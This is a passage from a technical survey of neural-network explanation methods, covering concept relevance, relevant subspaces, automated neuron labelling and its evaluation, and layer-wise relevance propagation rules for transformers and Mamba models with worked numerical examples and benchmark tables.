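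The two selections can differ because relevance also depends on the layers above. Under LRP-0, a neuron's relevance is its activation times a factor that those layers determine. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 in one picture and 4 in another, but the factor is 0.1 in the first and 1 in the second. The neuron's relevance is then 1 in the first picture and 4 in the second, even though its activation is higher in the first.

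Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a watermarked photograph of a safe, processed by VGG-16. They looked up the channels that were most relevant in the area of the watermark. The pictures that activated these channels most strongly suggested that they detected white strokes, but those in which the channels were most relevant suggested a narrower use, detecting white strokes in written characters.

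One of the channels, number 361, was also highly relevant for whistles, mops and can openers, whose pictures often had similar watermarks. But the network also used it for a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. "White strokes" therefore describes what the channel detects better than "written characters", which covers only one of its uses. Examples chosen by relevance depend on the class, so a name based on one class may not fit another.

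Relevance can also separate channels that look redundant. Several channels in another layer of VGG-16 responded to keys and buttons, often in the same places in a picture. For the class "remote control", two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, and one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop computer", the signs were nearly reversed. Merging these channels because they respond to similar pictures would have hidden how the network distinguishes the two classes.

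### A user study with a known cue

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people detect a spurious cue. They trained two versions of VGG-16, only one of which relied on a thick black border around the image. Participants recruited online saw explanations of predictions for pictures with the border and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. Five explanation methods were tested, each on a separate group of 25 people.

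With CRP and examples chosen by relevance, participants recognized the border's influence in 89.1 percent of the cases where it existed and ruled it out in 72.6 percent of the others. Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method and the second best in the study, scored 74.9 and 52.6 percent. Integrated gradients scored 53.7 and 49.7 percent, close to guessing, yet participants who saw its explanations were the most confident in their answers. Participants rated CRP lowest for clarity, perhaps because it showed them more material.

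The result supports adding examples to heatmaps, but participants still wrongly reported an influence in more than a quarter of the cases where the border had none. They also knew which cue to look for. The study did not test whether they could find an unknown cue, which Adebayo and colleagues' experiments showed is harder.

### Directions instead of neurons

A network can spread one concept over several neurons, and one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. In either case, a combination of neurons, which is a direction in the space of activations, may match a concept better than a single neuron does.

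Suppose fur activates two neurons with values 4 and 3, and LRP-0 multiplies these by factors of 2 and 1 to get relevances of 8 and 3. We can also describe the same activations with two new axes, one along (0.8, 0.6) and the other at right angles to it. The component along the first axis is 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5, and its factor is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, so its relevance is 11. The component along the other axis is zero, so its relevance is zero. The total relevance is still 11, but it is now all assigned to one direction instead of being split between two neurons.

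*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, by Pattarawat Chormai and colleagues, presents two ways to find such directions. One of them, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), finds the directions with the highest average relevance for a class. The better-known principal component analysis (PCA) can pick a direction in which activations are large even if that direction doesn't affect the network's output.

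Chormai and colleagues compared single directions with single channels by making heatmaps from the relevance that passed through each. They tested the heatmaps by pixel-flipping with image patches. The table gives the average class score that remained after flipping, so lower is better.

| Relevance passed through | VGG-16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
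| A random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| The most relevant channel | 7.67 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| The first PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| The first PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

On VGG-16, one PRCA direction did better than the whole layer. Chormai and colleagues suspect that negative signals in the full heatmap hide some mildly relevant features. On ResNet-18, PRCA's advantage over the best channel was smaller than the margin of error.

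The second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides a layer into several groups of directions, or subspaces. It starts from a random division and adjusts it step by step, favouring subspaces that are highly relevant in some images while keeping any one of them from taking nearly all the relevance. For the class "basketball", four subspaces separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

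Chormai and colleagues then deleted patches according to all four partial heatmaps at once. On VGG-16, the ordinary heatmap scored 5.97 (lower is better), random subspaces 4.07, groups of channels matched to named concepts 3.36, and DRSA 2.81. Much of the improvement therefore came from splitting the relevance, since even a random split lowered the score.

DRSA and PRCA also helped with known problems of heatmaps. For the watermark on cartons, DRSA's best subspace separated affected from unaffected images slightly better than the best SpRAy group. The chance that an affected image ranked above an unaffected one was 0.909 for DRSA and 0.842 for SpRAy. In another test, the researchers altered pictures of Tibetan terriers so that their LRP heatmaps resembled those of other images. The part of each heatmap that passed through the first PRCA direction stayed closer to the original than to the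 false target. Each test covered only one class.

The user still has to choose the layer and the number of subspaces, and name what each subspace contains. The subspaces must also be at right angles to each other, although the network's own concepts may not be.

### Explanations of interactions

Oliver Eberle and colleagues developed BiLRP, which attributes a similarity score to pairs of features. Thomas Schnake and colleagues extended the idea of explaining combinations to graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules by passing information between neighbouring nodes. Their method keeps one node per layer during the backward pass to obtain the relevance of a path through the graph, called a walk. With three layers and four possible steps at each node, 64 walks end at every node, so users usually need to group or select them.

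### A searchable map of neurons

CRP and DRSA still require someone to look at examples, which is impractical for thousands of neurons. SemanticLens uses a foundation model, a large pretrained model usable for many tasks, for much of this work. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses versions of CLIP, which places pictures and text in the same space, with each picture near its description.

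For each neuron, the program collects the images that activate it most, about 30 in the ImageNet experiments. CRP crops out the parts of each image that contributed little to the neuron's activation. The foundation model turns each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists is the neuron's position on the map. CRP also calculates how relevant the neuron is to individual predictions.

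A user can then search the map with a word or picture. When Dreyer and colleagues searched a ResNet-50 for "person", they found one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin. The network used the dark-skin neuron to recognize steel drums, which could make its predictions unfair.

They also audited the class "ox" by listing valid concepts, such as curved horns, and spurious ones, such as palm trees. They compared both lists with the neurons on the map, taking each neuron's relevance into account. The network relied partly on palm trees, carts and Indian people, because many training photographs showed farmers working with oxen.

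To test this, the researchers generated pictures with these features but no ox. Pictures with only one of the features almost always got a lower "ox" score than real ox pictures. When a picture combined all three, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time. An audit of 26 other classes found that every one had relevant neurons for spurious or background features, such as snow for "shovel".

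People are still involved in using SemanticLens, although Dreyer and colleagues describe it as operating without human input. In the ox example, some neurons matched none of the concepts on the initial list, and someone had to inspect them to see that they represented palm trees and watermarks. A failed search is also hard to interpret. No neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, which the researchers take as a gap in the network's knowledge, but the network might represent a breed through several neurons, none of which matches it alone.

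A medical example shows the same limitation. The researchers used a version of CLIP trained on skin images to examine a VGG-16 that detects melanoma. They found neurons for known warning signs, such as a blue-white veil, but also for rulers, band-aids and reddish skin. Removing 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer, all labelled as spurious, slightly improved accuracy on clean images. But accuracy on non-melanoma cases still dropped by more than 20 percent when they tinted the images red, so the labelled neurons evidently didn't carry all the information about redness. Retraining on images with added artefacts reduced the problem much more.

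SemanticLens also depends on which images the foundation model represents as similar. Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP relied on a logo when comparing garbage trucks, so a neuron for trucks could end up in the wrong place on the map because its example pictures contain logos. A concept that the foundation model can't distinguish from another won't have a separate place on the map.

The researchers tested part of this dependence with more than 200 online participants. The participants rated how similar, clear or polysemantic the examples looked, and their ratings correlated with the computed measures at 0.74 or more. For similarity, agreement varied between foundation models and was higher for newer versions of CLIP. These studies show that the map often groups pictures as people would, but not that the network uses the grouped pictures in the same way. Dreyer and colleagues point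 out that a zebra's stripes look like those of a striped fish, although a network may use them for opposite decisions.

### Neurons with several meanings

A single position or name also works poorly for a polysemantic neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), from researchers in Berlin and Potsdam, gives each neuron in a language model up to five descriptions. Their program collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1 percent of the neuron's activations and sorts them into five groups by meaning. Another language model then describes what the strongest examples in each group have in common. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had labelled as possibly having a single meaning responded to quantities, personal experiences and articles such as "a" before a noun.

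The researchers tested the descriptions with an approach that Laura Kopf and colleagues developed for image networks in *CoSy* (2024). A generator creates new examples from a description, and if the description is accurate, these should activate the neuron more than random examples do. *LINE* (2026), which presents a newer way of describing neurons, explains that generated pictures are useful because collections of natural pictures rarely isolate a single concept.

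The table gives the probability that a generated text activates the neuron more than a random text does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two rows are for features from sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations using a larger set of rarely active features.

| Model | Best of five descriptions | Average of five | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
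| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small, features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Scoring the best of five descriptions gives an unfair advantage over scoring a single one. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL's neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, slightly above the earlier method's score with its real descriptions. The score of 0.85 is well above that baseline, so at least one of the five descriptions usually fits, but the average description was no better than the earlier method's. For the comparison with human judgement, one co-author labelled only six neurons or features.

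### When a good score hides a bad description

Even a high score can be misleading. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that responds to all pets. The description "dog" is too narrow, but it gets a perfect score on a test that uses only pictures of dogs, because they all activate the neuron. "Animal" is too broad, but it gets a perfect score on a test that uses only pictures that activate the neuron, because they all show animals.

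Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks, one that randomly removes half of a concept's labels and another that adds wrong ones. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only 5 of the 18 scores they examined passed, and the two used by CoSy and PRISM did not. The descriptions may still be right, but a description can score high even if it covers only part of what the neuron responds to.

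*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) uses four scores to distinguish the ways a neuron's description can fail. Clarity measures whether texts generated from the description activate the neuron. Responsiveness measures whether natural texts containing the concept activate it, and purity measures whether other texts leave it inactive. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the strongest natural examples contained the word, but clarity was low because generated texts about belts failed to activate the feature. Another feature responded strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowered its purity.

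Puri and colleagues also examined published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. In a common test of such descriptions, a language model predicts a neuron's activations from its description, and the predictions are compared with the real activations. The 10 percent of neurons that scored best on this test had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and lower purity.

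The fourth score, faithfulness, measures the neuron's effect on the output. The researchers strengthen, weaken or reverse its activation and count how often the described concept appears in the text the model then generates. If the concept appears in 10 percent of the texts when the neuron is switched off and in 40 percent under the most effective change, the score is (0.4 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.33. A description can correctly identify everything that activates a neuron and still score zero if changing the neuron never makes the concept appear more often.

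## How is relevance passed through a transformer?

Transformers, like LSTMs, multiply activations by other activations, which the rules for layers with fixed weights don't cover. Two sets of rules address this. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) treats the attention weights as constants, an approach that later papers call CP-LRP. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also passes relevance back through the attention weights.

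### What an attention head computes

An attention head updates the list of numbers that represents one token, using information from other positions. It uses learned weights to compute a query for the position it updates, and a key and a value for every position it can draw on. The formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The head works in three steps.

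1. Multiply the query by each key, number by number, add up the products and divide by √d. This gives every position a score.
2. Apply the softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The results are the attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1.
3. Multiply each value by its attention weight and add up the products.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens, A and B, with scores of ln 4 (about 1.39) and 0. The exponentials are 4 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the value of A is 1 and the value of B is 3, the output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. In a real model each value is a list of numbers, and the head computes the same weighted sum for each entry.

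Each layer runs several heads side by side and adds their combined output to the token's list. A feed-forward layer, which is a small network that works on one position at a time, then makes its own addition. Before or after these steps, a normalization layer rescales the list. The original version, LayerNorm, computes

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(variance + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root of the mean square and doesn't subtract the mean.

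Some models also have gated feed-forward layers. LLaMa 2 computes two lists from the same input and multiplies them entry by entry, using one as a gate for the other. Mixtral 8x7b adds a routing layer, which uses a softmax to weight the outputs of several feed-forward networks.

### Why the older rules fail

In the example, the head's output neuron has relevance 1.4. If the attention weights were fixed, the ε-rule would give 0.8 to the value of A and 0.6 to the value of B. If the values were fixed, the same rule would give 0.8 and 0.6 to the two attention weights. But the weights and values both depend on the input, and applying the rule to both passes on 2.8 units of relevance instead of 1.4. Achtibat and colleagues prove that this doubling always occurs when the ε-rule or the z⁺-rule is applied to each factor in turn as if the other were fixed.

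Gradient × input doesn't conserve the total either. It assigns 0.8 and 0.6 to the values, which already add up to the output of 1.4, but it also assigns relevance through the scores. Raising A's score shifts attention towards A, whose value is lower than the output, so the output falls, with a gradient of −0.32. Multiplying this by the score gives −0.44. B's score is zero, so it gets nothing. A's score is the product of a query and a key, so gradient × input assigns −0.44 to each. The total is therefore 1.4 − 0.89 = 0.51 instead of 1.4. Ali and colleagues show that the discrepancy is twice the covariance between scores and values. It disappears only if high scores occur equally often with high and low values, which is unlikely because the model computes both from the same tokens.

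The softmax causes another problem because its input scores can't account for its whole output. When all N scores are zero, it still gives every token a weight of 1/N, whereas a linear layer without biases outputs zero when all its inputs are zero.

Gradient × input loses almost all relevance at a normalization layer. With ε close to zero, LayerNorm turns both (3, 1) and (5, 1) into (1, −1), so the slopes are zero. With longer lists, the slopes are not all zero, but doubling every input still leaves the output nearly unchanged, so the products of slopes and inputs add up to almost nothing. Ali and colleagues calculate the share of relevance lost as variance / (variance + ε). For a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.000001, that is 99.9999 percent, which Achtibat and colleagues give as 99 percent.

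### The first attempts

Ding and colleagues first applied LRP to attention in 2017, to see how a translation program chose its words. They used the standard rules, which don't conserve relevance in the product of attention weights and values.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues used this method on transformers that translated English into Russian, German and French. They computed how much each head of the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, contributed to the logit of the predicted word. In every layer, a few heads were far more relevant than the rest. One head in the first layer stood out in all the models and mostly attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

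They then trained the models to use as few heads as possible. The last heads to be removed were those that attended to neighbouring or grammatically related words, which were also among the heads with the highest relevance. Removing 38 of the English–Russian model's 48 encoder heads lowered its score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. So even rules that didn't conserve relevance could give a useful ranking of whole heads, which is easier than dividing one score exactly among words.

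Two groups tried to restore conservation in 2021. Voita and colleagues approximated the softmax by a linear function and divided the remainder, which the scores don't explain, equally among the scores. Hila Chefer and colleagues passed each attention weight's relevance unchanged to its score and rescaled the relevance of the product to keep the total the same. They then combined the result with the attention weights and gradients to make a heatmap. They dropped LRP in a later version because they got better results without it in layers that connect two sequences.

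Both treatments of the softmax can give relevance to a score of zero. In the example, suppose B's attention weight has relevance 0.3, which passes unchanged to B's score of 0. The next rule down has to divide 0.3 by zero, which is undefined, or by a tiny stabilizing number, which gives a huge result. When Achtibat and colleagues tried the two treatments on LLaMa 2-7b, the relevance of individual words ranged from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵. With CP-LRP and AttnLRP, it stayed between −4 and 4.

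### CP-LRP: holding the attention weights constant

Ali and colleagues avoid the softmax altogether. When they explain a prediction, they treat the attention weights that the model has just computed as if they were fixed weights. The head then becomes a linear layer, and LRP-0 applies:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ) R(yⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the attention weight that output position j gives to input position i. In the example, the value of A receives a relevance of 0.8, the value of B receives 0.6, and the scores receive none.

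*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is the signal-takes-all rule from LSTMs, with the attention weight as the gate.

For LayerNorm, Ali and colleagues hold the denominator constant and keep the subtraction of the mean. With the inputs 3 and 1, the denominator is 1 and the first output is 3 − (3 + 1)/2 = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If this output has relevance 1, the inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1, so the total relevance is conserved.

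As with the γ-rule, programmers can implement both rules by marking some numbers as constant in an ordinary gradient computation, usually with a command called "detach". Ali and colleagues detach the attention weights and the denominators of the normalization layers, then run ordinary gradient × input. This leaves the prediction unchanged and usually makes the computation slightly faster, because there are fewer gradients to compute.

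According to Arras and colleagues, the early code had no LRP rule for the activation functions in the feed-forward layers, and a complete implementation for transformers appeared only in 2023.

### AttnLRP: passing relevance through the attention weights

AttnLRP first splits the relevance of the product of an attention weight and a value equally between the two factors. Achtibat and colleagues justify this with Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be introduced. If both factors start at zero, the product stays at zero until both have been introduced. The second factor therefore contributes the whole product, and because each factor comes second in one of the two orders, each contributes half on average.

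In the example, A contributes 0.8 to the output and B contributes 0.6. A's value and attention weight each receive a relevance of 0.4, and B's each receive 0.3, so the total is still 1.4.

The 0.7 units at the attention weights then have to pass through the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues approximate the softmax by its slopes at the actual scores, which is a first-order Taylor expansion. If sᵢ is an attention weight and xᵢ its score, the slope of sᵢ with respect to xᵢ is sᵢ(1 − sᵢ), and the slope of any other weight sⱼ with respect to xᵢ is −sⱼsᵢ. Multiplying each slope by the score xᵢ, and by the relevance per unit of the weight concerned, gives two kinds of message:

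- from the token's own attention weight, xᵢ(1 − sᵢ)Rᵢ
- from the attention weight of another token j, −xᵢsᵢRⱼ

Adding them up gives the softmax rule:

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

The score of A receives 1.39 × (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.7) = −0.22. The score of B is zero, so it receives nothing. The rule assigns the remaining 0.7 + 0.22 = 0.92 units to a bias. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that a softmax gives every token some weight even when all the scores are zero. They follow Bach and colleagues in treating a bias as one more neuron, so they still count the 0.92 units as conserved.

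The score of A is a product of numbers from the query and the key, so its relevance of −0.22 again splits equally, with −0.11 going to each. This relevance then passes back to the tokens that produced the query and the key.

For normalization, AttnLRP uses the same rule as CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues derive it from deep Taylor decomposition with zero as the reference point, where each output depends only on its own input and so returns all its relevance to that input. This justification is weak because the choice of reference point is largely free, as Sixt and Landgraf objected. A better argument for the rule is that the obvious alternative loses nearly all the relevance.

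The equal split also applies to gated feed-forward layers and routing layers. Ali and colleagues had not discussed these, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to them by holding the gate constant. An activation function with one input and one output passes its relevance on unchanged. All other linear layers in language models use the ε-rule.

Image transformers need more smoothing than language models because their gradients are much noisier. Achtibat and colleagues therefore use the γ-rule for the convolutional layers and the linear layers outside the attention heads. When speed matters, they even recommend CP-LRP's treatment of the softmax, because it avoids one source of noise.

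### What each method leaves out

The table shows how the two methods divide the relevance of 1.4 in the example.

| Receives relevance | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Value of B | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Score of A | 0 | −0.22 |
| Score of B | 0 | 0 |
| Bias of the softmax | 0 | 0.92 |

CP-LRP shows what the head copied but not why it attended mostly to A. If the scores were swapped, the output would be 2.6 instead of 1.4, and a CP-LRP heatmap could not show which words caused the change. The query receives no relevance. Suppose a model answers a question about a text by copying a name from it. The words of the question determine which name the head copies, but CP-LRP assigns all the relevance that passes through this head to the name. The question can still receive relevance along other paths.

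AttnLRP does give relevance to the query and the key. In the example, this relevance is negative, which makes sense because attending to A, the token with the lower value, reduces the output. But about two thirds of the head's relevance goes to the bias rather than to any word.

Part of that is reasonable. If both scores were zero, the attention weights would be 0.5 each and the output would be 2, so the attention weights' half would be 1. Their half of the actual output is 0.7, so the scores lowered it by 0.3. The softmax rule assigns −0.22 to the scores. The remaining −0.08 is an error of the linear approximation, and this error also ends up in the bias.

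The error is much larger when a head attends almost entirely to one token. With scores of 10 and 0, the head copies A almost exactly, so the output is very close to 1. Equal attention would have given 2, so the scores have halved the output. But the rule gives the scores a relevance of only about −0.0005, because the softmax is almost flat at this point. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the bias absorbs all the relevance reaching the softmax here, and note that relevance still flows through the values. For such a head, though, AttnLRP explains the choice of token no better than CP-LRP does, and passes only half as much relevance to the values.

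The division of relevance between the scores also depends on where zero lies, as is generally true of contributions. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged, but the score of A would then receive −1.82 instead of −0.22, and the score of B 1.60 instead of 0. The sum is the same, but a reader would get a different impression of how much each token mattered.

### Computing both with ordinary gradients

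The first software for AttnLRP, LXT, replaced the gradient computation of every layer with explicit LRP formulas. Arras and colleagues show that this isn't necessary. To split relevance equally between a and b, the program writes the product as

½ab + [½ab]

and marks the part in square brackets as constant. The value is still ab, but the slope with respect to a is now ½b instead of b. Multiplying by a gives ½ab, which is half the relevance. The softmax needs no change, because its rule is already the same as gradient × input for that layer. Their program ran between 1.5 and 2 times as fast as LXT on two language models.

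AttnLRP and CP-LRP therefore differ from each other, and from plain gradient × input, only in what they hold constant. CP-LRP holds whole attention weights constant, while AttnLRP holds half of each product constant. Both also hold the denominators in normalization layers constant.

Storing the activations of every layer for the backward pass takes a lot of memory. Storing only some of them and recomputing the rest saves memory but adds a second forward pass. Methods that suppress one token at a time are slower but need almost no extra memory. In tests by Achtibat and colleagues on a machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics processors, those methods could handle a 70-billion-parameter model with a 4,096-token input, but LRP needed too much memory.

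### The ice bear and the candy store

Achtibat and colleagues also used AttnLRP to find relevant neurons in the feed-forward layers of the language model Phi-1.5. Each neuron in these layers adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the token's representation. Comparing that list with the model's vocabulary shows which words the neuron makes more likely.

Given the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicted "Arctic". Outside the first three layers, the most relevant neurons were mainly in the middle of the network. One of them, neuron 3948 in layer 17, was most active on Wikipedia sentences about low temperatures, and AttnLRP traced its activation to words such as "coldest" and "freezing". The neuron made words like "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing" more likely. For another prompt, "Children love to eat sugar and", the most relevant neuron was number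 5687 in layer 18, which favoured words for sweets.

The researchers then switched off the neuron for cold and strongly amplified the one for sweets. The model now continued "Ice bears live in the" with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a third neuron, which responded to dryness and sand, changed the answer to "desert".

This shows that AttnLRP can find neurons with a recognizable meaning in a large model, and that changing them can steer the output in the expected direction. It is weaker evidence that the relevance scores were correct. In the candy-store example, the researchers changed two neurons at once, so we can't tell how much the neuron for cold contributed to "Arctic". Strongly amplifying a neuron whose weights favour words for sweets will produce such words whatever its relevance was. The prompt had also changed slightly, from one ice bear to several.

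A more direct test would switch off only neuron 3948 on the original prompt and compare the drop in the logit of "Arctic" with the neuron's relevance. It would also need neurons chosen in other ways for comparison, such as at random or by activation. The demonstration also does not depend on what is new in AttnLRP, because CP-LRP can assign relevance to feed-forward neurons too and excludes only the queries and keys.

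### Models that keep a running summary

The cost of attention grows with the square of the text's length, because every token looks at every other. *Mamba* (2023) presents a design whose cost grows only in proportion to the length. A Mamba model reads the tokens in order and keeps a summary h, called the state, which it updates at each step t:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Aₜ controls how much of the old state to keep, Bₜ how much of the new input to add, and Cₜ what to read out. All three depend on the input, so the model can retain different information for different inputs.

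In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) found three places where gradient × input fails to conserve relevance, and changed each of them.

The SiLU activation function, SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1. At z = 2 the output is 1.76, but gradient × input assigns the input a relevance of 2.18. Holding σ(z) constant when computing the gradient brings the relevance back to 1.76.

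Like attention, the state update multiplies variable quantities together. MambaLRP treats Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ as constants. If the old state is 2, Aₜ is 0.5, the new input is 3 and Bₜ is 1, the new state is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4. A relevance of 4 then splits into 1 for the old state and 3 for the new input.

Finally, Mamba multiplies the result by a gate that depends on the same input, so gradient × input counts the relevance twice. Holding half of the product constant, as in AttnLRP's formula, removes the doubling. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried holding one whole factor constant, but preferred the equal split because it stays closer to the direction of the gradient.

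MambaLRP treats the memory the way CP-LRP treats attention, and the gate the way AttnLRP does. It has the same limitation as CP-LRP, since it shows what the model stored in memory but not which words made it keep or discard information. Biases in the linear and convolutional layers still absorb some relevance.

### Relevance for positions

Attention alone does not account for word order, so transformers need separate information about each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier rules overlook the relevance of this information. They redefine the input as token-position pairs and add rules that divide relevance between each token and its position.

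Some models start by adding a list of numbers for the position to the list for the token. The ε-rule is enough to divide the relevance between the two. If an entry is 3 from the token plus 1 from the position, and has relevance 2, the token receives 1.5 and the position 0.5. According to Bakish and colleagues, ignoring the position's 0.5 violates conservation, but that depends on what counts as the input. Ali and colleagues checked conservation with the combined list as the input, so the token's relevance already included the position's share.

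The case is stronger for rotary encoding, which the Llama models use. In each layer, it rotates every query and key by an angle that depends on the position. The position therefore affects only the attention scores, and CP-LRP gives these no relevance. Bakish and colleagues build on AttnLRP instead. They treat the rotation and the query as two factors of a product and give half of the relevance to each, then do the same for the key. They record positional relevance separately for each layer and add up all the layers in the final heatmap.

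This last step keeps only positive relevance. As a result, the finished heatmap doesn't preserve the total relevance that the rules conserve, and it can't show that a word's position counted against the prediction.

### Rules for elementary operations

Libraries such as LXT and Zennit attach rules to whole building blocks of a network. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead attaches them to elementary operations such as addition and multiplication. Its program, DynamicLRP, works on the computation graph, the record of every operation that the software keeps to compute gradients. A model therefore needs no code of its own if all its operations already have rules.

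This record doesn't contain everything LRP needs. For c = a + b, both slopes are 1 whatever a and b are, so the software doesn't store the two numbers, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. If a = 3, b = 1 and the relevance is 8, a should receive 6 and b should receive 2.

DynamicLRP solves this with a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise. The program postpones dividing the relevance and continues down the graph until it reaches operations with stored values. It uses these values to recompute a and b, divides the relevance, and then applies the rules for the operations it passed.

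Lee and Millan Arias wrote rules for 47 kinds of operation and checked them against the graphs of 15 models, including Mamba and the speech recognizer Whisper. The rules covered 99.92 percent of the 31,465 operations in these graphs.

This coverage makes LRP easier to apply to new designs, but it doesn't determine which rule is right. CP-LRP and AttnLRP divide the relevance of a product differently, and the right choice may depend on whether one factor serves as a gate. A computation graph shows only that the model multiplied two quantities, so a person still has to decide how to divide the relevance between them.

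## How well do the transformer rules stand up to testing?

CP-LRP and AttnLRP can divide the same logit very differently. AttnLRP usually does better in tests that remove many tokens or check whether relevance falls on words known to matter. CP-LRP agrees better with the effect of removing one token at a time, at least on one dataset. Both results have exceptions and depend on the type of model.

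### The 2024 evaluation

The first large comparison came from AttnLRP's developers. Achtibat and colleagues tested LLaMa 2-7b on predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles and on classifying film reviews from the IMDB website as positive or negative. They replaced one token after another with zeros and recorded the logit at each step. They did this twice for each text, once starting with the most relevant token and once with the least relevant. With N steps, the score is

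(1/N) Σₖ (f(x with k least relevant tokens removed) − f(x with k most relevant tokens removed))

A method scores well if the logit stays high in the first run and falls sharply in the second. Both runs remove the same number of tokens at each step, so some of the damage caused by the zeros cancels out. This makes the score more robust than that of ordinary pixel-flipping, which uses only one order.

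They also tested two models on SQuAD v2, a collection of questions about short passages in which the correct answer is marked. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly. They counted how often the most relevant token was part of the answer. They also measured the overlap, which is the number of tokens that are both marked and positively relevant, divided by the number that are either.

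The table gives the results, with the overlap in brackets. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, and the version here also weights them by gradients. AtMan suppresses one token at a time inside the attention heads.

| Method | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | LLaMa 2, IMDB | Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.08) |
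| Gradient × input | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
| Integrated gradients | 4.05 | 1.23 | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 9.79 | 1.61 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
| AtMan | 3.31 | −0.20 | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) |
| CP-LRP | 7.85 | 1.72 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 2.50 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

AttnLRP came first or tied for first on every measure except the overlap for Mixtral, where AtMan did better. On Wikipedia, most of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP came from the run that started with the least relevant tokens, where the average logit was 9.08 for AttnLRP and 6.43 for CP-LRP. In the opposite run the two were close, at −1.85 and −1.42. AttnLRP was therefore mainly better at identifying words that had little effect on the model's output.

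The SQuAD scores depend on the assumption that the model relies only on the marked answer. For the question "In what country is Normandy located?", AttnLRP gave the most relevance to "France" in the passage, while CP-LRP gave the most to "Normandy". The test counts the CP-LRP heatmap as wrong, although the model probably needed the word "Normandy" to find the answer. Achtibat and colleagues accept that the assumption isn't quite accurate but consider it good enough to show a trend.

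Only part of the gap on Mixtral comes from the attention rules. When Achtibat and colleagues replaced CP-LRP's rules with AttnLRP's one type of layer at a time, the new attention rules raised the score from 0.50 to 0.70, the rules for gated feed-forward layers raised it to 0.78, and the rule for the routing layer raised it to 0.96. On Wikipedia, the attention rules accounted for about half of the improvement. For the gated and routing layers, Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with an extension of CP-LRP that they had written themselves. On Flan-T5, which they describe as having neither kind of layer, the two methods scored almost the same.

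### Image transformers

For image transformers, the choice between the ε-rule and the γ-rule matters far more than the treatment of attention. Achtibat and colleagues ran the same removal test with pixels on 3,200 ImageNet photographs. With the ε-rule throughout, CP-LRP scored 2.53 on the ViT-B-16 network and AttnLRP scored 2.79. Using the γ-rule outside the attention heads raised these scores to 6.06 and 6.19.

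| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
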